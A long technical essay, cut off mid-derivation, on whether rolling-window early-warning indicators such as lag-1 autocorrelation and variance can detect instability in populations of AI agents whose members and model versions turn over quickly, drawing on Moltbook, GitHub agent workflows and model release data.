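# Detecting instability when agents and model versions are replaced faster than it can be measured

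## How a rolling window warns of instability, and what it assumes

Early warning signals are statistical patterns that tend to appear in a series of measurements before a system shifts abruptly from one state to another. Ecologists look for them in lakes, fisheries and forests, and climate scientists in ocean currents and ice cores. The two most common indicators are how widely a measured quantity fluctuates and how closely each measurement resembles the one before it. When both increase, the system may be taking longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers could in principle use the same method to monitor a population of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that pursue tasks, use software tools and interact with one another under little human direction.

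Both indicators are calculated from a stretch of past data, which describes the present only if the system has stayed much the same throughout. That assumption is reasonable for a lake but doubtful for AI agents, because companies replace the models behind them, operators start and stop them, and the agents that remain change how they act.

### A ball in a valley

When small knocks push a ball up the side of a valley, it rolls back to the bottom. If the valley slowly grows shallower, the ball still spends its time near the bottom, but each knock carries it further and it takes longer to return. Eventually the rim on one side sinks to the level of the floor, and the ball rolls into another valley. A record of the ball's average position might show very little change before that moment, but its wobble would have become considerably larger and slower.

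The ball's position represents the state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake. The valley floor is an equilibrium, a state in which the influences on the system balance. The valley's shape depends on parameters, background conditions such as the rate of fishing. A tipping point is a threshold past which the system moves to a different state instead of returning to its old one. A bifurcation is one kind of tipping point, where a change in the parameters makes an equilibrium disappear or lose its stability.

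*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the most familiar case, the fold bifurcation, with a harvested animal population. As hunters take more, the equilibrium population shrinks somewhat. At a critical harvesting rate, the stable equilibrium (the valley floor) meets an unstable one (the hilltop beside it), both vanish, and the population collapses. It recovers only after harvesting falls well below the critical rate.

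Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain bifurcations. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) trace the idea to the physics of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. They credit Wissel with extending it in the 1980s to systems that approach a bifurcation.

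A system can tip without the valley flattening first. A large shock or a chance run of smaller ones can throw the ball over the rim of a deep valley, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down before any of these. They also describe models in which the valley narrows and steepens as the danger grows, so that both indicators fall. By contrast, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, discuss a model of grazed prey in which both indicators rise although the population declines smoothly and has no threshold to cross. Slowing down is therefore evidence about how the system recovers from small disturbances, and an approaching tipping point is one possible cause.

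### The linear recovery model

Close to its floor, almost any smooth valley has the shape of a parabola, which means that the pull back towards the bottom grows in proportion to the distance from it. Write x for the measured quantity and μ for its equilibrium value. Then

dx/dt = −λ(x − μ) + noise of strength σ

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The first term on the right is the pull towards μ, and λ is the recovery rate. The noise is a series of small, independent shocks. Without it, a disturbance would shrink in proportion to exp(−λt), falling to about 37% of its original size after the recovery time, 1/λ. As the valley flattens, λ falls towards zero and the recovery time grows without limit.

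Nobody can read λ directly off a noisy record, but it leaves a mark on two quantities that anyone can compute. Let y = x − μ be the distance from equilibrium, and suppose that observations come at intervals of Δt. Over one interval the old distance shrinks by the factor exp(−λΔt), and the new knocks add some amount e:

y(t + Δt) = exp(−λΔt) · y(t) + e

Multiply both sides by y(t) and average over a long record. The product of e and y(t) averages to zero, because the new knocks are independent of where the system was before them. So the average of y(t + Δt) · y(t) equals exp(−λΔt) times the average of y(t)², which is the variance. Dividing by the variance gives the correlation between one observation and the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation, written AC1 or φ:

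AC1 = exp(−λΔt)

The variance follows from a balance. In each unit of time the noise adds σ² to it, and the pull towards equilibrium removes 2λ times its current value (the 2 appears because variance measures squared distance). The two cancel when

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Le Penru and colleagues work through both derivations in full, writing the recovery rate with the opposite sign.

Suppose someone measures a system with σ = 1 once a day. At λ = 0.5 per day, the recovery time is 2 days, AC1 is 0.61 and the variance is 1. If λ drops to 0.1 per day, the recovery time rises to 10 days, AC1 to 0.90 and the variance to 5.

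Variance is less reliable than AC1 because it depends on σ as well as λ. If σ² grew fivefold while λ stayed at 0.5, the variance would also rise from 1 to 5, but AC1 would not change. *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about satellite and climate records, and adds that a change in a sensor's signal-to-noise ratio can shift both indicators even when stability has not changed.

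AC1 also depends on how often observations are made, and the interval between them has to be short compared with the recovery time. If the same person had measured every thirty days, AC1 would have risen only from practically zero to 0.05 while the recovery time grew fivefold, and the difference would be barely detectable in a record of realistic length.

Another exception is a system that moves in steps and overcorrects, such as a market in which every seller reacts to last week's price. The factor that multiplies the old distance can then be negative, and the system loses stability as the factor approaches −1. *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation* (2026) shows mathematically that the correlation with the previous step (AC1) then falls towards −1, while the correlation with the step before that rises towards 1. A monitor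 that only checks for a rise in AC1 would miss this kind of instability.

### The rolling-window procedure

Analysts check whether λ is falling by estimating AC1 and the variance repeatedly along the record. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the steps in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* and tried them on a simulation with a known tipping point. In the simulation, a resource grows and grazing consumes it. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. They kept only the data from before the collapse.

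The first step is to remove the trend. A slow decline in the average makes neighbouring observations resemble each other for reasons unrelated to recovery, and Dakos and colleagues warn that this can produce spurious signals. They smoothed the record with a weighted moving average, using a bandwidth of 10% of the record's length, and subtracted the resulting curve. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

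The analyst then computes each indicator from a window, a stretch of data of length T. Dakos and colleagues used a window of 485 points, half of the usable record. They computed AC1 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the first 485 points, then moved the window forward one point at a time, recomputing both until they reached the end of the record. The 970 observations gave 486 successive values of each indicator. Windows can be much shorter, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 observations as the minimum for a usable estimate.

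The last step summarizes the trend in the indicator values as a single number, usually Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Across all possible pairs of windows, τ is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, five windows with AC1 values of 0.60, 0.66, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.78 make ten pairs, of which nine rise and one falls, so τ = 0.8. τ ranges from −1 for an unbroken fall to +1 for an unbroken rise. Because it uses only the order of the values, a single extreme value cannot dominate it.

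In the simulation, τ for AC1 was 0.944 after detrending and 0.911 before. A τ of 0.944 means that the later window had the higher AC1 in about 97% of pairs. The standard deviation also rose. But a large τ can arise by chance, because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points and the whole record has room for only two windows with no data in common. The result therefore needs to be tested against data that contain no approach to a tipping point.

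Outside simulations built for the purpose, the method needs long records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, applied it to a detailed climate model in which fresh water gradually shuts down the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards. The indicators gave up to 250 years of warning, after about 550 years of monitoring. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied the same pair of indicators to the real circulation and estimated when it might tip. People dispute whether such records are long and clean enough, but they at least track the same ocean throughout.

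### What the window assumes

Both formulas describe a system with one λ, one μ and one σ, so an estimate from a window makes sense only if all three stay nearly constant within it. The general term for this is stationarity, which means that a process's statistical behaviour does not change over time. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, notes that most methods settle for an approximate version, in which the mean, variance and correlations hold steady. He describes the window length as a compromise, since a short window is more nearly stationary but a long one gives a more accurate estimate.

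The rolling window is meant to detect changes in λ, but each estimate is calculated as if λ were fixed. The method therefore requires λ to change very little within any one window but a great deal over the whole record. Smith and colleagues explicitly assume that λ and σ are constant inside each window, and that slow outside change, such as a warming climate, is negligible over that span.

For a population that changes only through the replacement of agents and model versions, the condition amounts to an ordering of three times:

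recovery time (1/λ) ≪ window (T) ≪ turnover time

The sign ≪ means "much shorter than", and the turnover time is the time in which half of a population's activity passes to new agents or new model versions. The left-hand inequality ensures that a window contains many recoveries, because observations within a single recovery are nearly copies of one another, however many there are. The right-hand inequality keeps the window from spanning a large replacement, which would mix the behaviour of two populations and produce an AC1 and variance that may not describe either.

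The slower of the two systems above has a recovery time of 10 days, so a window covering ten recoveries lasts 100 days, and the turnover time should be at least several hundred days. If the turnover time is instead 50 days and replacement continues at a steady pace, three quarters of the activity at the end of the window comes from agents or versions that were absent at its start. Cutting the window to 20 days reduces this mixing but covers only two recoveries. The problem gets worse as a tipping point approaches. If λ halves, the recovery time doubles to 20 days, and ten recoveries take 200 days.

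A population of agents can change within a single window. Model updates and the entry and exit of agents can shorten the turnover time until the right-hand inequality fails. Adaptation by the agents that stay can change λ, μ and σ even where that inequality holds. All three kinds of change matter for interpreting an experiment that applied AC1 directly to AI agents. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated small communities of language-model agents that work in shared factories, give or seize resources, and drop out when they can no longer feed themselves. They used prompts to turn about half of the agents away from a particular value and measured the AC1 of population size from one simulated day to the next. It was 0.985 in unaltered communities, 0.993 when they suppressed benevolence, and 0.958 when they suppressed attachment to tradition.

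A separate estimate supported the indicator's ranking of these communities. The distance between the stable population and the level below which a community collapses was 19.0 agents in the unaltered case, 5.4 without benevolence and 21.4 without tradition. But the linear model fits the communities only loosely. In those without tradition, autocorrelation turned negative at lags of eight to ten days, which exponential decay cannot do. The runs also began with anywhere from 3 to 33 agents, so some of the measured correlation may come from populations still growing or shrinking towards equilibrium. The study compared separate communities under fixed conditions, with every agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did not test a rolling window on a changing population.

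This design excluded model updates. Zhang and colleagues repeated the work with a Mistral model and found similar patterns, but they caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. If so, a provider that replaces the model behind a working population could change λ, μ and σ for every agent running on it at the same moment, and could also move the tipping point. If the provider does not tell its users about the change, known as a silent update, they do not know the date at which to cut the record.

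Entry and exit change a population more gradually. Agents disappeared from the simulated communities when their resources ran out, and the communities could also grow. Each departure or arrival changes the population's composition, meaning the share of activity that comes from each type of agent or model version, so the average behaviour can drift even if no agent changes.

Agents can also adapt, changing their behaviour while the membership stays the same. The simulated agents kept summaries of recent days and used them to choose whom to help and whom to attack. An agent that learns from its memory can change its strategy under the same name and model version, so the change does not appear in a membership list or release log, and turnover time does not account for it. A population with no replacement can therefore still break the assumption of constancy, so the window also has to be short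 compared with the time over which strategies change.

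## How quickly AI agents and model versions are replaced

A rolling window has to be much shorter than the turnover time, so using one on AI agents requires knowing roughly how long agents and model versions last. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, offers a public record of agents coming and going. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic communities, except that its members are meant to be AI agents and people are meant only to watch. A person sets up each agent and writes its instructions, and the agent then visits the site on a schedule. The site's identity checks are weak, so some accounts may belong to people or simple scripts.

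### Short lives on Moltbook

In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from the first 12 days, 28 January to 8 February. They found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented at least once. The median account lifespan, defined as the time between an account's first and last observed action, was 2.48 minutes. An hour after their first action, 40.8% of accounts were still active, falling to 23.6% after 24 hours and 13.1% after 72 hours.

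The definition gives a lifespan of zero to the 46.3% of accounts that acted only once. This is largely why most of the population appears to disappear within an hour, which would leave no measurement window short enough. The median account ranks just above this group, so its lifespan is a poor guide to how long agents that acted more than once lasted. Among accounts with at least two actions, the same figures imply that 76% lasted an hour and 44% lasted a day.

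The crawl also missed most of the site. Moltbook held about 717,541 posts by the end of those 12 days, according to *Behind the Prompt* (2026), while Price and colleagues collected 20,040, or less than 3%. They collected at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. An agent that posted ten times over a week might appear in the sample only once, which would make its measured lifespan zero.

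A short observation period lowers the figures further. Suppose every agent stays for exactly ten days and agents arrive at a steady rate during a 12-day study. The study records the full lifespan of agents that arrive in the first two days, but only three days for an agent that arrives on the ninth day, because the study ends before that agent leaves. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The average observed lifespan is 5.8 days, and after the first two days, the later an agent arrives, the shorter its observed lifespan, although all the agents are alike.

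Price and colleagues found that mean lifespan fell from 85.0 hours for the earliest 12-hour group of arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest. Some of the difference may be real, since the first agents to join could have had more committed owners. But an account that arrived in the last 12 hours could not have had a measured lifespan of more than 12 hours, and the published averages do not correct for this.

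The usual correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which calculates survival one step at a time, using only the agents still under observation at each step. Suppose 20 of 100 agents stop on their first day, and 30 of the remaining 80 arrived too recently to be observed for a second day. If 10 of the other 50 stop on the second day, the estimated share that survives two days is 80/100 × 40/50 = 64%. Dividing the 40 agents known to be active after two days by the original 100 would give only 40%. The method still requires a rule for deciding when a quiet agent has stopped.

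*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days, until 9 March. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped, meaning that their last action came more than two days before the end of the crawl. The largest group stopped around 1–2 February, during a spike in activity. The five-action minimum excludes one-off visitors, but the percentage doesn't show how long agents stayed active. An agent that posted for five weeks and one that posted for ten minutes both count as stopped, and an agent that posts once a week probably does too. A longer study would tend to produce a higher percentage, because more agents would have had time to leave.

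A third study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers the eight months from the launch to 6 October and counts 184,909 agents that posted or commented at least once. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. From June onwards the study's crawler caught only about 85% of new posts, but that gap is too small to explain the fall. Arrivals also fell, and by October only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. Turnover measured in the launch weeks is therefore a poor guide to later months.

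### Counting agents and counting activity

Most of Moltbook's agents had left by October, but the remaining ones still produced roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. When AC1 and variance are calculated from the daily number of posts, an agent that writes a thousand posts affects them far more than one that writes a single greeting. The turnover time therefore refers to half of a population's activity, not half of its members.

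Turnover by head count and turnover by activity can differ greatly. Suppose a population of 1,000 agents has 900 visitors that each write one post and are replaced after a day, and 100 residents that each write 81 posts a day. The residents write 8,100 of the 9,000 daily posts. If half of the residents leave every 200 days and similar agents take their places, newcomers will make up half of the population in less than a day but will account for half of the activity only after about 170 days.

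Activity on Moltbook is uneven enough for something like this to happen. In the sample that Price and colleagues collected, 46% of accounts acted only once, and together they produced about 3% of the posts and comments. The 1,017 accounts with more than 20 actions (6.7% of the total) must have produced more than half, because the rest could have made at most about 76,000 of the roughly 212,000.

Uneven activity slows turnover only if the busiest agents stay, but a spam account can write thousands of comments in an afternoon and then disappear. Zerhoudi and colleagues provide some evidence that busy agents do stay. Among the agents still present at the end of the 40 days they studied, the 100 most active had made about 546,000 posts and comments. That was close to 7% of everything in the dataset, from fewer than one in a thousand of the agents observed. Lasting agents therefore produced at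 least that share of the activity, but these figures don't show how much of the rest came from them. A direct measurement would count how many of one week's posts came from agents that had been absent a month earlier.

Few agents arrived in October, which also suggests slower turnover, since so few newcomers can't account for much of the activity unless each posts a lot. Departures could still change the average behaviour, because the remaining agents would write a larger share of the posts.

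The number of agents can also be much larger than the number of people who control them. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by Wiz, a cloud security firm, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. If one person loses interest, dozens of agents may stop on the same day.

Agents that do a recurring task seem to last much longer. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) found automated workflows that call a coding agent, for example to review each proposed code change, in the histories of 6,345 GitHub projects. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, they estimated that about 10% of projects removed all such workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. These estimates exclude 174 projects that removed the workflows on the day they added them.

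These figures are based on project files, which don't show how often an agent ran or which model version it used. A project also counts as keeping its agent if it swaps one product for another, so the underlying agents may change faster than the estimate suggests. Removals sometimes came in groups, which an average rate of loss would hide. For example, 33 projects connected with the software company Pulumi dropped GitHub's Copilot together, and 32 projects that maintain packages for the R programming language dropped their agents on 13 September 2026.

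### Successive model versions

An agent can keep its name, memory and instructions while its operator moves it to a newer model. Model release dates show how often operators face that choice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced a comparison of how long each model had led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of these leads may look shorter than they were.

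An agent that stays with one company's models may not be affected when another company takes the lead. The time between its own provider's releases matters more, and Epoch AI's release dates give similar figures for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and five successors by 28 May 2026, an average of one every 74 days, and the last came only 42 days after the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by April 2026, an average of one every 65 days.

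Some operators switch to a new model on the day it is released, while others keep the old version until the company withdraws it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked how long users stayed with each model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter produced the study of its own customers with the venture-capital investor Andreessen Horowitz. The study grouped each model's users by the month in which they started and counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The two that lasted best were people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and about 40% of them were still using the model in the fifth month.

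If those groups had shrunk at a constant rate, half of their users would have left in a little under four months. This is probably close to the slow end of turnover on OpenRouter, where customers can change models very easily. But the figure counts users regardless of how much each one used the model, so it has the same weakness as a head count of agents. It also counts users as retained if they stopped using a model and later returned, as happened in several groups of DeepSeek users.

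The study measures activity by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers processed with open-source models. A year later, no single model accounted for more than a quarter of these tokens, and some new models had gained substantial use within weeks of release.

If a population adopts each new version, a gap of about 70 days between releases leaves very little time to measure it. The slower system in the earlier example took 10 days to recover from a disturbance, so even a window spanning the whole gap would contain only seven recoveries. If the window has to be a fifth of the gap, or 14 days, and contain ten recoveries, the population must recover in about 1.4 days.

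### Changes that nobody announces

Release dates are public, but according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), providers also silently update models already in use, for reasons of safety, cost or infrastructure. The version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X had three such incidents in 2025. Each involved a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

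Few outsiders regularly check whether the model behind an API has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a tiny request every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers make a model available, and tested whether the models' output probabilities had shifted. Over more than four months, they found 37 likely changes at 29 endpoints. Rates differed between providers, with endpoints at Fireworks changing an average of 2.2 times a year and those at Chutes 0.8 times.

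Those rates may overstate how often behaviour changes in a way that matters, because the test can detect a single step of additional training and doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The test also works only on endpoints that reveal the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. But changes add up across a population of agents. If the agents rely on 30 endpoints and each changes once a year, one of the endpoints changes about every 12 days, although any one change may affect only a small share of the agents.

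A change to Moltbook's instructions could reach every agent at once, because agents fetch a checklist from the site, by default every 30 minutes, and follow it step by step. Using archived copies, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instruction files in 40 days, or about one a week. They attribute several abrupt shifts in activity to these changes, including a surge to 148,897 new posts a day around 11–12 February while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, a redesigned checklist halved the number of daily posts. The evidence is mainly the timing of these shifts, and the site was also changing in other ways during this period.

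## Choosing a window length and removing trends

A window of ten recovery times, as used in the examples so far, is too short to show whether λ has fallen by a third, because the typical error in λ at that length is about 45%. How much longer the window should be depends on how fast the system changes. Detrending requires a similar judgement about how slow a movement must be to count as a trend rather than a fluctuation.

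### How much data an estimate of λ needs

Two windows from the same unchanging system give different values of AC1, because each contains its own run of random knocks. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen put the variance of the estimated AC1 at about 2λΔt²/T. When observations are frequent, dividing an error in AC1 by Δt gives the corresponding error in λ, so

variance of the estimated λ ≈ 2λ/T

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and dividing it by λ gives a relative error of √(2/(λT)). The product λT is the number of recovery times in the window. A window of 50 recovery times therefore gives a relative error of 20%, and a window of 200 gives 10%. If the recovery time is 10 days, a 20% error requires a 500-day window. If the system weakens and its recovery time doubles, the same error requires 1,000 days.

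The formula no longer contains the interval Δt, so sampling faster barely helps once observations are close together compared with the recovery time. For a system that recovers in 10 minutes, one observation a second gives 60 times as much data as one a minute, but the standard error of λ falls by only about 5%. According to *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020), even a continuous record of fixed length cannot determine λ exactly, although it would determine σ. *Non trivial optimal sampling rate for estimating a Lipschitz-continuous function* (2024) adds that closely spaced observations can make an estimate of a drifting mean worse, because they are so strongly correlated.

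Detecting that λ has dropped below an earlier value can take less data than measuring it precisely, because the difference grows as the system weakens. With frequent observations and a 95% confidence level, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for AC1 gives a window of about 63 of the original recovery times to detect a halving of λ, and about 22 to detect a fall to a quarter. A monitor restricted to short windows can therefore detect only a large loss of stability. The comparison also needs a baseline window of the same length from before the change.

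In a model of the Atlantic circulation, a 50-year window could reveal the rise in variance only after the system had covered more than half the distance to its tipping point. At that stage, detecting the rise in lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) required a window of about 75 years. Variance had this advantage in a model where the noise amplitude, σ, was constant.

### When λ changes inside the window

A window also gives an out-of-date value if λ is changing. Suppose λ changes at a steady rate r. The estimate is then close to the value at the middle of the window, half a window ago, so it differs from the current value by about rT/2. Adding the square of this lag error to the sampling variance gives the mean squared error:

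mean squared error ≈ 2λ/T + (rT/2)²

The first term shrinks as the window gets longer, while the second grows. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −2λ/T² + r²T/2 = 0, and so the best window is

T* = (4λ/r²)^(1/3)

A population with a recovery time of 10 minutes has a λ of 6 per hour. If λ is on course to halve to 3 per hour in a day, r is 3/24, or 0.125 per hour per hour. The best window is then (4 × 6/0.125²)^(1/3), or about 11.5 hours, with a combined error of about 21%.

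| Window | Recovery times covered | Sampling error | Lag error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 58% | 1% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 41% | 2% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 36 | 24% | 6% | 24% |
| 11.5 hours | 69 | 17% | 12% | 21% |
| 24 hours | 144 | 12% | 25% | 28% |

If the turnover time is a week and replacement is steady, newcomers account for about 5% of activity by the end of an 11.5-hour window, so the population stays nearly the same throughout. If the turnover time is an hour, almost none of the agents or versions active at the start remain at the end. A window one-fifth as long as that turnover time would last 12 minutes, little longer than one recovery takes, and the sampling error alone would exceed 100%. A long window could still work if the newcomers behaved just like the agents they replaced, but the data in a short window can't show whether they do.

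Faster change increases the error even with the best window. If λ halved in an hour instead of a day, the best window would be 1.4 hours and the error about 60%. The error also grows during a slow decline. Once λ in the original example has fallen to 3 per hour, the best window is about 9 hours and the error is 33%. The formula assumes a straight-line change and depends on a rate that nobody knows in advance, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

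In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) found that heating a tube faster shortened the warning time before it became unstable. They blew air through a metre-long duct over an electrically heated mesh. Above a critical heating power, the duct begins to produce loud, sustained oscillations. They raised the voltage at various constant rates and computed AC1 from one-second windows, each long enough for at least 100 oscillations. The time between AC1 passing 0.4 and the onset of the oscillations was proportional to the rate of heating raised to the power −0.76, so doubling the rate cut the warning time by about 41%.

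Engineers can sometimes calculate a suitable window length from their system's equations. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) uses a 15.7-second window because the uncontrolled system's slowest recovery rates take about that long to observe. Nobody has comparable equations for a population of AI agents, so an analyst would have to estimate the recovery time from the same data they are monitoring.

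Ecologists often avoid the calculation by using a fixed share of the record. Laitinen and Lahti (2022), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, describe half the record as a common default for the window, and they chose a detrending bandwidth of 10% by eye. Neither share depends on the recovery time or the turnover time. A month of agent data would get a 15-day window whether the agents lasted an hour or a year. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) gives a better reason for limiting the share. The window must leave enough successive indicator values to show a trend. The example's 11.5-hour window fits only twice into the day in which λ halves.

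### What detrending removes and leaves behind

A moving average is the simplest estimate of a trend. In live monitoring, it can use only past observations. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) uses a backward-looking average for disease surveillance because health agencies could easily understand and run it. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) applies the same method to the rotor speeds of a four-rotor drone. After detrending, AC1 in real flight data rose as the drone approached loss of control.

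A Gaussian kernel weights observations along a bell-shaped curve, so nearby ones count more than distant ones, and its bandwidth sets the curve's width. The kernel usually uses data from both sides of each point, but at the newest observation only past data are available. The trend estimate is therefore least certain at the point that matters most for live monitoring.

Seasonal decomposition separates a record into a repeating cycle, a slow trend and a remainder. A common version, STL, estimates the cycle and the trend with local regressions, which fit simple curves to short stretches of data. Records of agent populations may need similar treatment, because people's working hours and the agents' own schedules can create daily or half-hourly cycles.

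With all of these methods, a narrow bandwidth removes slow fluctuations along with the trend, which lowers AC1. In the earlier example, the system's recovery time lengthens from 2 to 10 days and AC1 in daily data rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Subtracting the average of the latest 10 days changes those AC1 values to 0.56 and 0.79. These would imply recovery times of 1.7 and 4.1 days, so a fivefold slowdown would look like little more than a doubling. With a 100-day average, the final AC1 would still be 0.90.

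A wide bandwidth leaves some of the trend in the data and raises AC1. Suppose the recovery time stays at 2 days and the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1, but the equilibrium drifts by 3.5 units over the window. If detrending misses this drift, the variance doubles and AC1 rises from 0.61 to 0.80. The recovery time would appear to have more than doubled, although stability had not changed.

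The bandwidth must be long compared with the recovery time and short compared with the time over which the equilibrium moves. If turnover moves the equilibrium within a few recovery times, no bandwidth satisfies both conditions. Even subtracting the window's own average biases the estimate of λ upward. A standard approximation for this bias is 4/T, where T is the window length, which is 40% of λ for a window of ten recovery times and 8% for one of fifty. *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025) finds in numerical experiments that bias and mean squared error shrink as the sample grows. When λ is falling, the upward bias and the lag error both make the system look more stable than it is.

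### How much the settings change the result

The usual check is to repeat the analysis with many window lengths and bandwidths. Lenton, Livina and colleagues did this in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012) for three records from the end of the last ice age and three climate models known to be approaching a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. They varied the window length from 25% to 75% of each record and also changed the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Kendall's τ across all settings.

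| Record or model | Data points | τ for AC1 | τ for variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ice core (Vostok) | 513 | 0.00 ± 0.32 | −0.48 ± 0.31 |
| Greenland ice core (GISP2) | 132 | 0.04 ± 0.18 | 0.45 ± 0.17 |
| Tropical Atlantic sediment (Cariaco) | 2,111 | 0.42 ± 0.22 | −0.31 ± 0.16 |
| CLIMBER-2 model | 783 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.79 ± 0.16 |
| GENIE-1 model | 37,600 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
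| GENIE-2 model | 5,270 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | −0.07 ± 0.31 |

The settings made almost no difference in GENIE-1, which combined very slow change with a very long record, but in the Antarctic record they determined whether AC1 rose or fell. With narrower bandwidths, Lenton and colleagues reproduced the rise that an earlier analysis had found, but with wide ones AC1 fell. They discounted the wide bandwidths because the smoothed curve visibly failed to follow the record. That is reasonable, but the conclusion that AC1 rose depends on this judgement. A different indicator of slow recovery, which has built-in detrending, fell for every window length they tried.

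Frequent sampling can also hide slow behaviour, as it did in GENIE-2. The model's yearly values mostly reflected fast changes in the atmosphere, and AC1 rose only with bandwidths above about a tenth of the record. When Lenton and colleagues averaged the data over five-year blocks, AC1 rose robustly because the slower behaviour of the ocean became visible. Minute-by-minute counts of agent activity could have the same problem if they mainly reflect when agents are scheduled to run.

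Other climate studies differ on how robust the indicators are. In the simulated Atlantic collapse that Boulton and colleagues analysed, a 400-year window gave a τ of 0.79 for AC1 and 0.39 for variance. Both indicators generally still rose when the window and bandwidth were changed, but variance fell when a narrow bandwidth removed the slow fluctuations. *Early warning signal for a tipping point* tested 30 reconstructions of slow swings in Atlantic surface temperature with several window lengths, and all 90 tests gave a positive τ, between 0.39 and 0.77. But *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* found no consistent rise in AC1 and variance over various 300-year periods before a collapse in another climate model.

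Financial markets are closer to AI agents in speed. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examines seven episodes in which falling cryptocurrency prices set off chains of forced sales. For each variable, it tries 39 combinations of settings and counts how many give a significant rise. The combinations use detrending windows of about 2 to 16 hours, indicator windows of half an hour to 4 hours, and one to three days of data before the event. The warning signals differed from one event to another. The combinations reuse the same data, so a rise under all 39 would not count as 39 separate confirmations.

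### Gaps and outliers

Missing and extreme values also distort the indicators. They can arise when a crawler fails for a few hours or an agent floods a site. In *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 series of 1,000 points each and deleted 1%, 10% or 20% of the values. They estimated the recovery rate from AC1 and from the variance, and the two estimates agreed less as the gaps increased. One missing value removes two neighbouring pairs from the AC1 calculation but only one point from the variance, so the two estimates no longer use the same data. Filling the gaps by interpolation makes the record artificially smooth, which raises AC1.

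Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the values with extreme ones and found that AC1 consistently fell as the outliers grew, while the estimate based on variance changed little. Isolated outliers therefore make a system look more resilient and can delay a warning. If one value in twenty becomes a spike four standard deviations from the mean, a true AC1 of 0.90 drops to about 0.47. The effect also depends on how long the disturbance lasts relative to the sampling interval. A day-long burst of spam is an isolated spike in daily data, but in hourly data it is 24 high values in a row, which would raise AC1.

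Le Penru and colleagues recommend checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems if an analyst first converts both into recovery rates. Liu and colleagues show that the variance-based rate uses a noise estimate that depends on lag-1 autocorrelation. In a record without gaps, the size of the first data point mainly determines how closely the two rates agree, whatever process produced the data.

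### Estimating λ and a moving equilibrium together

Detrending first and estimating λ afterwards can assign part of the recovery signal to the trend. Smith and colleagues avoid this by estimating both in one regression. They start from the linear recovery model but let the equilibrium μ move with time. Rearranging it gives

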